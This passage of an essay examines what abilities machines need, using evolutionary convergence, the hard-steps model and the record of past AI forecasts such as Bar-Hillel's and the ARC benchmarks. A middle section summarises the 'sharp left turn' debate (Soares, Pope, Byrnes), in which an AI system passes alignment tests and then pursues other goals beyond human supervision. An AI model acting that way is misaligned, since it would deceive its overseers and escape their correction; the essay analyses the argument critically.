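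Minnich and Hovde (2025), two microbiologists who ran a rival experiment, reject this interpretation in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They report that another strain, *E. coli* K-12, gained citrate use within 12 to 100 generations when citrate was the only food. It also did so within a week or two when they moved the cells to fresh liquid weekly instead of daily but otherwise kept Lenski's conditions. They blame the long delay on Lenski's daily transfers and on his choice of strain, which has a broken gene that is intact in K-12. They put the chance of the two mutations that Lenski's strain needed at about one in 10^14. Roughly 10^14 cells had lived by generation 33,000, so they argue that no special history is needed to explain the wait.

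Their experiments show that citrate use is not rare for *E. coli* in general. But their calculation gives every generation the same chance, so it does not explain why later cells succeeded more often in the replays. The outcome also depended on a gene that broke long before 1988, which is itself a form of historical contingency. Their letter is therefore better evidence against the ability being intrinsically improbable than against contingency. It is also a warning for designers about elicitation, because a slightly different test schedule cut the time the ability took to appear from 15 years to two weeks.

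The laboratory discovered the ability through a routine check for cloudiness. Researchers had thought that citrate use might evolve, but they had set up no special test for it. In January 2003, a colleague noticed that one flask was cloudier than the rest. Cloudiness had always meant contamination before, so the laboratory discarded the population and restarted it from a frozen sample. The researchers checked for citrate use only after the restarted flask turned cloudy too, in April. Nobody had intended to reward the bacteria for using citrate. Blount traces the large amount of citrate to a recipe from the 1940s, in which it helped penicillin kill bacteria, and which later laboratories had no reason to change.

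Across the many such experiments in the 2018 review, populations ended up most alike in overall fitness, less alike in their traits and least alike in their genes. Populations that are equally fit in their home environment often differ in fitness when researchers move them to another. If neural networks behave similarly, two models with the same benchmark score could perform quite differently on a task that neither was trained on.

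### Crows and apes

Crows, ravens and jays are corvids, a family of birds. The psychologists Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued in *The Mentality of Crows* (2004) that corvids and apes separately evolved the same cognitive tools: causal reasoning, flexibility, imagination, and the ability to think about future events.

Memory is one of the better-supported parallels. In 1998, Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide wax worms and peanuts. Jays prefer worms, but worms rot. After four hours, the birds searched mainly where they had hidden the worms. After 124 hours, birds that had learned about rotting searched for the peanuts instead. They must have kept track of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago.

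Planning is harder to establish, because associative learning can lead to the same choices as foresight. Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported in 2017 that ravens which had learned to open a box with a particular tool would choose that tool from a tray of objects when the box was absent, then use it when the box came back, up to 17 hours later. The ravens did about as well as apes in similar tests. Johan Lind simulated these tests in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018) with a program that only strengthens links between situations, actions and rewards. It closely reproduced the results for both ravens and apes without modelling the box's return, because the tool had gained value from its earlier connection with food.

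Lind's result shows that an animal could pass these tests without planning, though ravens may still be able to plan. That two distant lineages pass the tests is therefore not evidence that the tests require planning.

The brains differ visibly. In mammals, much of the relevant processing takes place in the neocortex, a sheet of tissue with six layers. Birds have no such sheet. The corresponding part of their brain, the pallium, consists largely of clusters of cells. In February 2025, the journal *Science* published three papers on how far these structures correspond:

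- Rueda-Alaña and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared developing chicks, geckos and mice. They found that neurons in circuits with equivalent functions form at different times and in different brain regions, and they concluded that birds and mammals arrived at advanced sensory processing separately.
- Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, found that chickens share most types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of others, with mammals and reptiles. Many types of excitatory neuron have diverged.
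- Hecker and colleagues, in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each cell type. They also found close matches among inhibitory neurons and mixed ones among excitatory neurons, though one region of the bird pallium resembled the deep layers of mammalian cortex.

So birds and mammals seem to perform similar functions with different circuits, though those circuits are built partly from inherited components. Findings in chickens may not hold for crows, and none of the three papers tested memory or planning. Applying these results to the circuits a raven uses to choose a tool is therefore still an inference.

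Crows and apes are also less independent examples than 320 million years of separate evolution suggests, because both started with neurons, a vertebrate brain and a body that had to find food. Octopuses are more distantly related. Their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived over 500 million years ago and was probably a simple worm-like animal. Octopuses also learn and solve problems, but they too have neurons and need to eat. Convergence among all three groups makes it plausible that any animal that relies on intelligence to survive will have memory and flexible learning. It doesn't show that machines need these features, because all the evidence comes from animals.

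### Selected for reproduction, capable of mathematics

Natural selection favoured brains that helped our ancestors deal with food, danger and other people. Those brains later turned out to be capable of mathematics, although proving theorems had not helped any ancestor leave more children. In *A central AI alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2022) uses this history to predict how AI development will go. His main concern is alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its designers want.

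He expects that an AI system will eventually generalise far beyond its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He thinks it will probably not need explicit training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. He calls this jump a "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system will not stay aligned through it.

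The prediction about alignment is based on the history of human reproduction. Selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an animal's success at passing on its genes, including through relatives. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings these drives led them to pass on their genes even though they did not pursue fitness as a goal. When humans became able to reason about fitness, they still did not adopt it as their aim, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

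According to Soares, a system that keeps improving will tend to develop good general reasoning from almost any starting point, because many different training tasks involve the same orderly world and so reward the same accurate ways of thinking. But good reasoning can serve any goal, Soares argues, so there is no equally strong pressure on the system to adopt the goal its designers intended.

If Soares is right, a system could pass every alignment test before the jump and fail afterwards. This also makes his claim hard to check. Soares admits that sceptics will probably remain sceptical until it is too late, because people already have most of the advance evidence he expects. He names some things that might change his mind, such as a technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass certain levels of ability without a sharp turn.

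Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. Most of what an animal learns dies with it, and only slow changes in genes carry over to the next generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting people pass on what they had learned. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, estimates the effect by supposing that a brain makes two learning updates per second over a generation of 20 years:

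$$2 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion updates}$$

Evolution updates genes once per generation. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture still changes about 100,000 times faster than genes. So human abilities rose sharply when culture began, without any sudden improvement in the brain.

The fraction of one in 10,000 is a guess, and an update to a brain is hard to compare with an update to a gene pool. But even if the guess were wrong by a factor of a thousand, culture would still be far ahead of genetic evolution, so Pope's main point holds. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, and the network keeps what it learns. They don't run a billion steps of learning, delete the result and keep only a slight change to the starting design, so an AI system has no comparable store of wasted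 learning to tap suddenly.

Pope also rejects Soares's comparison with condoms, which treats modern humans as a system that was trained in one environment and then behaved differently in another. He argues that each person's brain learns afresh, so ancient and modern humans are more like two separate training runs on different data. He still thinks AI progress could speed up abruptly, for example if AI systems do much of the research on AI, but he wants people to argue for that from how the research works.

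Pope goes further, saying that nobody should cite evolution in forecasts of AI development, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, since past cases nearly always work by somewhat different mechanisms. The objection seems fair against Pope's strongest wording, because an analogy can still suggest a mechanism to look for. But once someone has identified the mechanism, the forecast should depend on whether AI development has it, and the analogy adds little.

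In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025), who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, accepts much of Pope's criticism and tries to justify the warning without appealing to evolution. Byrnes says that progress in knowledge requires producing ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on them. Pope's account of culture covers how ideas spread but neglects how they are produced and selected. Byrnes says that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data from outside. AlphaZero also improved without outside data, but it had a perfect chess simulator to determine who had won. Human mathematicians made progress for centuries using only their own sense of which ideas were coherent.

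Byrnes imagines replacing evolution with a designer called Ev, who can plan. Ev builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain, and tests them in the Africa of the time, where the drives work well. She then leaves, and returns to find ice cream, video games and contraceptive pills. Her mistake was to choose drives for a world that humans then changed. Similarly, a developer could choose a system's objectives carefully, test them well, and still be surprised once the system starts creating new options for itself.

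This is a better argument than the original, because the objection that evolution is blind and wasteful doesn't apply to it. Its weak point is that Ev is absent, whereas developers can watch their systems, stop them and correct them. Byrnes agrees that this makes a considerable difference, but he doubts that human supervision will keep up with a system that makes discoveries by itself. Beren Millidge and Pope are more hopeful, because it is usually easier to know what people want than how to bring it about. A person can be firmly against making a plague without knowing how to make one, and a system could learn that preference long before it has the ability.

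Byrnes and Pope thus disagree mainly about whether AI systems will accumulate discoveries without people checking each step, and evidence from evolution can't settle that. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that publicly available models did not yet combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. Pachocki's later report of a model that resolves open mathematical problems suggests progress in producing ideas and perhaps in selecting them. It does not show whether such a model builds on its own results over months, as a research community does. Developers could test this by letting a system work on a subject for a long time and checking whether its later results depend on its earlier ones.

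### What our own existence cannot show

Some people also use evolution to make a more optimistic argument about building AI. They reason that because a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers working deliberately should be able to produce it too, perhaps fairly soon.

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a problem with this in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten, or suppose it arises on one in 10^30. In either case, whoever asks the question will be living on a planet where it did arise, because nobody is around to ask on the others. The observation that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore certain under both hypotheses, and by the usual rule for updating on evidence,

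$$\frac{P(\text{easy} \mid \text{we exist})}{P(\text{hard} \mid \text{we exist})} = \frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})} \times \frac{1}{1}$$

it leaves the odds where they were. Philosophers call this an observer selection effect. Some of them reject the calculation, on the grounds that one should give more weight to hypotheses under which more observers exist. On that view our existence does favour the "easy" hypothesis. Shulman and Bostrom consider both approaches and leave the dispute open.

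Crows are useful evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve because humans could have existed without them. If crow-level intelligence were wildly improbable even for animals with brains, we would expect to find it only among our own ancestors and close relatives. We also find it in birds, and octopuses are clever enough to be a partial third case. So a crow's brain is probably not very hard to evolve from a simple vertebrate brain. We can't use crows to judge how hard the stages they share with humans were, such as the origin of life and of complex cells, because those had to happen for anyone to be here. We also can't use them to judge the step from an ape's intelligence to a mathematician's, which only one lineage has completed.

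The physicist Brandon Carter hoped to learn about the difficulty of the shared stages from their timing. In his "hard steps" model of 1983, intelligent life requires *n* unlikely events, in order, before the planet becomes uninhabitable at time *T*. If event *i* happens at a small average rate λᵢ, the chance that all of them happen in time is about

$$\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n \,\frac{T^n}{n!}$$

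The rates of the hard steps affect how many planets succeed, but they hardly affect when the steps happen on the planets that succeed. On those planets, the dates of the *n* steps look like random points on a line of length *T*, the planet's habitable time, with an average gap of *T*/(*n* + 1). With five steps and 5.5 billion habitable years, the average gap is about 0.9 billion years, even if one step typically takes 100 billion years and another takes 100 trillion. The history of life can therefore fit the hard steps model quite well, but we can't infer from that fit how hard any step was.

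In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question the model's basic assumption and propose that there may have been no hard steps. Humans may have appeared late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for them. Large animals, for instance, need a lot of oxygen, and the air contained too little for most of Earth's history. They also offer two explanations for steps that seem to have happened only once. Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out, which is close to Vermeij's point about old innovations, or the first lineage to succeed may have prevented later ones from taking it.

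This alternative hypothesis has some geological support, but nobody has yet shown that it is right. Even so, it makes the late arrival of intelligence poor evidence that intelligence is intrinsically difficult. An ability can come late because it is hard or because something it needs was missing, and in AI the missing thing might be computing power or data. Under either explanation, designers can't use the timing of evolution to predict when AI will develop an ability. All that remains of the optimistic argument is that physical systems with human abilities are possible, which the existence of the human brain shows, however few planets produce one.

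### What engineers can leave out

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, complains that studies of AI's future have often made biological assumptions without saying so. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, holds that engineering and biological evolution differ profoundly. Several of his contrasts bear on which features a machine needs:

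- In people, learning and competence come together. Developers can separate them and release a system that performs a task without learning anything further.
- An animal learns mostly from its own experience. Machines can pool theirs, so every car in a self-driving fleet can benefit from what one of them met on the road.
- New abilities can come from research and development, so a system doesn't have to be able to modify itself.
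- A machine can have human-like skills without having human-like goals.

Evolution also can't start again, as an engineer can after throwing away a prototype that never worked. Every one of our ancestors had to survive and reproduce, and new organs had to develop from old ones.

These contrasts show that the number of lineages that share a feature matters less to a designer than whether the reason they have it also applies to the machine. Almost every animal avoids injury and tries to stay alive, because lineages that did neither disappeared, but a translation program works well without any wish to survive. The reason for memory, by contrast, applies to some machines. A jay needs memory because the ground looks the same whether or not there is a worm underneath, so it can't choose well from what it sees at the moment. A machine that works for days on a problem, with most of the relevant facts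 out of view, is in the same position and will need some record of the past, even if only a text file.

Drexler's contrast fits a company that assembles products better than it fits the inside of a trained network. Each small adjustment in training only reduces the current error, and no engineer chooses between the Clock and Pizza methods. Training resembles selection in that respect, and Gould's doubts about replays apply to the circuits that training produces.

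Gould thought the history of life on Earth could not be rerun, but developers can rerun the training of a small network many times. They can change the random starting point or one early choice and see which features come back. Each run takes hours or days, whereas Lenski's bacteria took 15 years to evolve the ability to use citrate. A feature that returns in every run might still not appear in a larger network trained on other data, but training a small network is much closer than evolution to the process the designer is trying to foresee.

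## How good were past guesses about what machines would need?

We can learn little about abilities such as translation or conversation by retraining small networks, because only large systems have them. For those abilities, we can instead check past claims about what machines would need. Since the 1950s, researchers and philosophers have claimed that a machine would need a particular feature to do a particular task, and many of the machines they had in mind now exist.

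A single machine that succeeds without a feature refutes the claim that machines need it, but no machine can prove the claim, because a later design might succeed without the feature. The strongest support for such a claim is that every successful system so far has the feature and there is a good reason why.

### Chess without general intelligence

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought programs that strong would have general intelligence and might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

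In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions per second on specially built chips and scored them with a formula that engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It could do nothing but play chess. Few predictions about AI have been refuted so clearly, largely because Hofstadter had made such a clear claim. Whether Deep Blue really understood chess doesn't matter here, since the claim was about winning.

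Hofstadter's mistake was natural. A machine can play chess well by checking millions of positions, but human brains are too slow for that. Human masters consider few positions and rely on recognising patterns, which plausibly draws on much of the mind.

### The box in the pen

Translation is harder to judge. The best-known argument that it needs knowledge of the world comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher who had been one of the first people to work full time on machine translation. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) uses the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who finds his lost toy box. The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Readers see this at once because they know the usual sizes of these things, but no dictionary or grammar contains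 that knowledge.

His colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he dismissed as a fantasy. Someone who knows a room contains eight chairs also knows it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same in the right circumstances.

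His claim that no program could get the sentence right is now false. Current language models handle it easily, and nobody had to enter an encyclopedia by hand, because the models learned what they needed from ordinary text. Bar-Hillel (1962) also said that the quality of fully automatic translation would never approach that of qualified translators. In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk then showed professional translators whole documents instead of single sentences, and the professionals preferred the human versions. Even so, the system had certainly approached professional quality, because people could tell the difference only by reading whole documents.

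The other claim was that good translation needs world knowledge, and whether that is true depends on what counts as world knowledge. If anything that lets a network choose "playpen" counts, the claim is true by definition. Testing it requires evidence of world knowledge that is separate from the translation itself.

There is some evidence of this kind, and it is mixed. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) had commercial systems translate English sentences like "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation" into languages that mark the doctor's sex. The systems often translated the doctor as a man anyway, presumably because the word "doctor" is more often used of men. So systems that were good enough for everyday use were partly relying on word associations. But Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered a small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome,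 and the model's answers to related questions changed as well. This suggests that the model stored the location as something like a fact and used it for several purposes.

Bar-Hillel's claim therefore seems to hold for the hardest sentences and for the best current systems. He acknowledged that it didn't apply to all translation, since a whole scientific article might contain no sentence like the one about the pen. He also advised the field to build machine aids and have a person correct the output, which is how many professional translators now work.

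### Tests that seemed to need common sense

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque turned sentences of this type into a test. He called them Winograd schemas, after an example by Terry Winograd, a pioneer of language-understanding programs. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if you replace "big" with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Since the two versions differ by a single word, Levesque expected that counting which words occur together would not help much and that a machine would need common sense.

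At the first contest, in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly. By 2019, language models trained further on similar questions had passed 90%. That year Sakaguchi and colleagues published WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 new problems, after filtering out many that a program could solve using word associations. The best systems at the time scored at most 79% on it, while people scored 94%. Some of the earlier success evidently came from clues that the designers hadn't noticed.

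So passing the original test did not require common sense. Today's models may still have it, since GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 and could do many other things that seem to require some. But the original test was not a reliable way to detect common sense, and designers who test a system for a worrying feature could find their own tests unreliable in the same way.

Other researchers made an even broader claim. They called certain problems, including computer vision, language understanding and translation, "AI-complete" because they thought a machine that could solve any one of them would have everything needed for human-level intelligence. They adapted the term from "NP-complete" in the theory of computation, which describes a group of problems where a fast method for solving one could be used to solve all the others quickly.

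Mathematicians establish NP-completeness by proving that one problem can be converted into another, but nobody had a method for converting driving a car into translating a letter. The translation networks of the 2010s translated well and did nothing else, so translation of that quality did not require other abilities. However, the systems that now translate best are general language models that also write programs and solve mathematical problems. Researchers who expected full language understanding to arrive together with many other abilities were roughly right, although they had no proof that the abilities had to arrive together.

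### Bodies and one-year-olds

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI research of his time, most of which tried to reproduce intelligence by writing down facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that skilled people do not work this way. A programmer who writes a rule needs another rule to say when it applies, and so on without end. People avoid this problem because they have bodies and needs and are always in some situation, so certain things stand out to them as relevant.

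Dreyfus's argument against relying on hand-written rules has held up very well. The expert systems of the 1980s, which held thousands of such rules, tended to fail on anything outside their narrow subjects, and the successful systems since then have mostly learned from examples. His positive claim, that skill needs a body and a situation, has held up less well, since language models converse, program and prove theorems without a body.

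A defender of Dreyfus could reply that these models learned from text written by people with bodies. That may help explain why they work so well, but it changes the claim from the machine needing a body to the writers of its training data needing one. It also doesn't explain AlphaZero, which learned without a body or human games and still developed what looks very like a master's feel for a position. There is little to dispute about physical skills such as nursing or carpentry, since a machine can't do those jobs without some sort of body.

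In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to do well on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this difference, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. The older skills are so highly refined that they feel effortless to us and are hard for engineers to match.

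People use this claim about difficulty to predict which abilities machines will gain last, and its record is mixed. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet machines do it well. They still lag at moving about and handling objects. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind system sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in 2026 with a success rate of 96%. That is impressive, but it still means one failure in 25 attempts at a repetitive job in a controlled place. Driving is another skill where machines lag. A teenager needs fewer than 100 hours to learn it, as Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* points out, whereas Waymo's self-driving vehicles had logged millions of hours by 2025 and were still working up to motorways and snow.

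The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox mainly reflects what AI researchers find worth working on. If so, the pattern could arise by selection, since few researchers would study tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or tasks that look hopeless for both. The remaining tasks would be easy for one and hard for the other, even if human and machine difficulty were unrelated. The trouble with robots is still real, but this possible selection effect is a good reason not to use the paradox to forecast abilities that nobody has tried to build.

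### Lists of ingredients

By the 2010s, neural networks were clearly learning a great deal, and critics began to ask what they still lacked. Lake, Ullman and colleagues gave a detailed answer in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They wanted machines to have:

- an infant's basic grasp of physical objects and of other people's goals
- causal models that explain what the machine observes, as opposed to mere patterns
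- compositionality, the ability to build new ideas by recombining old parts
- the ability to learn how to learn, so that earlier tasks speed up later ones

One of their examples was *Frostbite*, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo. DeepMind's network had played each of its games for about 924 hours, nearly 500 times as long as the human it was compared with, but it still did badly at *Frostbite*.

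They wisely did not insist that engineers program these ingredients in by hand, since one of them, compositionality, can come from training alone. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard kind of neural network on a long series of small language puzzles, each with different word meanings. It learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did in the same experiment. It is still unclear whether large models have the other ingredients or do without them. The complaint about the amount of data still holds for training as a whole, since a child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words used to train a language model.

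Yann LeCun, who helped invent the networks behind modern image recognition, proposed an architecture with six modules in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The modules are a perception module, a world model, a cost module that scores how bad a situation is, an actor that proposes actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the other five for each task. The world model would predict an abstract summary of what happens next and leave out unpredictable details, such as the motion of each leaf on a tree.

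LeCun also has an argument against models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and mistakes are independent and never repaired, then an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability

$$(1 - e)^n$$

With *e* at 1% and *n* at 1,000, this is about one in 23,000. The arithmetic is right, but it rests on the false assumption that mistakes are never repaired. Models that write out their reasoning often go back and fix errors, and they now produce correct arguments many thousands of tokens long.

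This counts against the argument, but LeCun may still be right about what human-level intelligence needs. He left Meta to found a company that builds world models, and in 2026 he still maintained that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence. His architecture is one of several proposals, and no one has shown that it can reach that level or that it is the only one that can.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

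François Chollet, a French software engineer, made the claim that is easiest to check against recent results. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge. To measure this, he created a set of puzzles called ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has a new rule, so memorised answers are of little use.

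Chollet argued that language models mostly retrieve memorised patterns and so could not do this kind of abstraction. Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that Chollet called such models a dead end on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. At first the scores were consistent with his view, with GPT-4o scoring about 5% in 2024. But that December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computing power. Chollet acknowledged a breakthrough and guessed that o3 was searching through possible solution programs written in ordinary language.

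That guess preserves his claim by assuming that the model has the feature he said was missing. He may have been right, because models that only predict text had done badly and o3 had extra training in reasoning. But outsiders couldn't inspect o3, and he made the guess after the result. By November 2026, the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, listed several models at 98.5% on the original benchmark and one at 95.8% on its harder successor, so systems built on language models can now acquire whatever these puzzles require.

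A third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It consists of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the score for a level depends on the number of actions *h* that a good first-time human player used and the number *a* that the machine used:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

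A machine that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%, so a machine with a very low score may still have learned something. Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet thought at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

Rapid improvement followed. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model 30.2% in July. For September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for one model, which differ because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and decides what it can remember:

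| Harness | What GPT-6 Astra could keep between moves | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, the same for all companies | notes that the model chose to write down | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, using OpenAI's own features | its hidden reasoning and a condensed record of earlier play | 99.9% |

Only the Standard score allows a fair comparison with other companies' models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared the 99.9% with an earlier OpenAI model's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Comparisons using the later scores near 100% on ARC Prize's results page require the same caution, because the page doesn't name the harness and its figure for GPT-6 matches the adapter run.

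The gap between the two scores also fits the idea that a system needs memory when it acts over many steps with most of the facts out of view. With the reasoning setting off, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, against 35.2% in the Standard harness. There was presumably little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from the fuller record of earlier play. The exact form of memory needed seems open, since written notes were enough for more than half of the score.

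ARC Prize expected that machines would need far more actions than people even after learning to solve the games, and it reports that this guess was wrong. On 96% of levels, Astra, run in the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. ARC Prize still doesn't consider Astra AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals. That is a fair point, and it had said before scores jumped that a high score wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

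Astra wrote its notes on the games in a compact code of its own, with symbols for objects, positions and planned moves. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, finds this extraordinarily vindicating. Marcus (2026) also admits in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders know little about how the system works. Whether Astra supports him depends on what he was claiming. It supports the claim that a capable system would use explicit symbols, though one would have to stop the model from writing such notes to find out whether it needs them. But as far as outsiders can tell, it is evidence against the claim that engineers would have to build the symbolic machinery in.

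### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that engineers usually make things worse in the long run when they build in what they know. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from 2019, he describes a pattern from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

1. Researchers build their own understanding of the subject into a system.
2. This helps at first and is satisfying to them.
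3. Progress then levels off, because the system can only use what they gave it.
4. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, and a method that simply uses more of it, through search or learning, overtakes the hand-built system.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build methods that can discover things and leave the discoveries to the machine. His lesson casts doubt on claims that engineers will have to put something in by hand.

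Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, objected within days that people still supply plenty of structure. Researchers designed the networks that transformed computer vision to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in a picture, so the networks didn't have to learn to do this. AlphaZero's designers likewise gave it the rules of the game and a search method.

Later work on vision suggests how to reconcile the two. In 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested a network with much less of this built-in structure. When they trained it on about 1.3 million images, it did worse than the older design, but with 300 million images it did as well or better. The structure had been a substitute for data, so it was very useful to anyone who didn't have enough images to do without it.

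The ARC puzzles show the same tradeoff. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million connection strengths that keeps the two-dimensional layout of the grids. It solved about 76% of the first benchmark's public puzzles after roughly four hours on one chip, but only 17% on the second benchmark. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and solved 13% of the second benchmark's public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Both papers' results are self-reported and far below those of the leading models. Still, they show that some degree of abstraction requires neither huge scale nor a neural network.

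Some built-in structure also carries over to new tasks better than other structure. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness handmade for one ARC-AGI-3 game, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The memory features in OpenAI's adapter are not specific to any game, and they helped across nearly the whole benchmark. Sutton's lesson seems right about structure built for one game, but much less clearly right about general features like memory. Sutton also has doubts about language models, because they learn mainly from what people wrote and not from their own experience.

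### What flight needed

Inventors who wanted to fly faced a similar problem. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved powered flight separately, and all of them flapped their wings. By the standards of evolutionary convergence, this is excellent evidence that powered flight requires flapping, and many inventors built machines with beating wings.

Around 1800, the English engineer George Cayley separated two jobs that a flapping wing does at once, holding the animal up and driving it forward. A fixed wing can do the first if something else does the second. Its lift is

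$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_L$$

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the wing's area and *C_L* a number that depends on its shape and angle. For level flight, *L* must equal the weight. Nothing in the formula mentions flapping, and a propeller can supply the speed. Animals flap because muscles pull back and forth, and no animal has grown a freely spinning propeller.

A flying machine needs an upward force equal to its weight, or it falls. Control turned out to matter as well. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, steered by shifting his body and died in 1896 after a gust upset his glider. The Wright brothers concluded that control was the main unsolved problem, and worked out how to twist the wings to keep their gliders level before adding an engine in 1903.

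The claims about AI divide in much the same way. When Hofstadter named general intelligence as a requirement and Dreyfus named a body, they were describing the people who already had the skill. The claims that held up best, such as Bar-Hillel's about world knowledge, concern information that a machine must get from somewhere to do the task. Sentences about pens and boxes, for example, are ambiguous to a reader who doesn't know how big pens and boxes are. Such claims are also vaguer, which makes them easier to defend. They reveal little about the internal mechanism, just as knowing in 1850 that a flying machine needed lift didn't show an engineer what the wing would look like.

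### The guesses that people forget

Hofstadter's guess is famous because it failed publicly. Guesses that come true soon seem obvious and people stop quoting them, so the well-known cases probably make past guesses look less accurate than they were.

In a 1949 memorandum, the American mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that a computer could work out the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, called this a fallacy because the surrounding words are enough only for an intelligent reader. Modern language models choose the right meaning in large part by using thousands of surrounding words, but they also need knowledge gained in training. Both men were therefore partly right, though Weaver was closer in pointing to the surrounding words. Bar-Hillel's paper also has a section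 warning against overestimating statistics, but statistical methods later became the basis of successful translation.

Other researchers also bet early on learning and scale. Turing proposed his child machine in 1950. In 1976, Moravec argued in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* that a shortage of computing power was holding AI back. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle". The programs were still improving when the training text reached a billion words, and the researchers suggested that the field put more effort into collecting text and less into clever algorithms.

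Hindsight makes these people look better too, however. They are remembered as far-sighted because learning eventually succeeded, but that took a long time. In 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early learning machine, to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see and write. Plans based on that forecast would have failed for the next half century.

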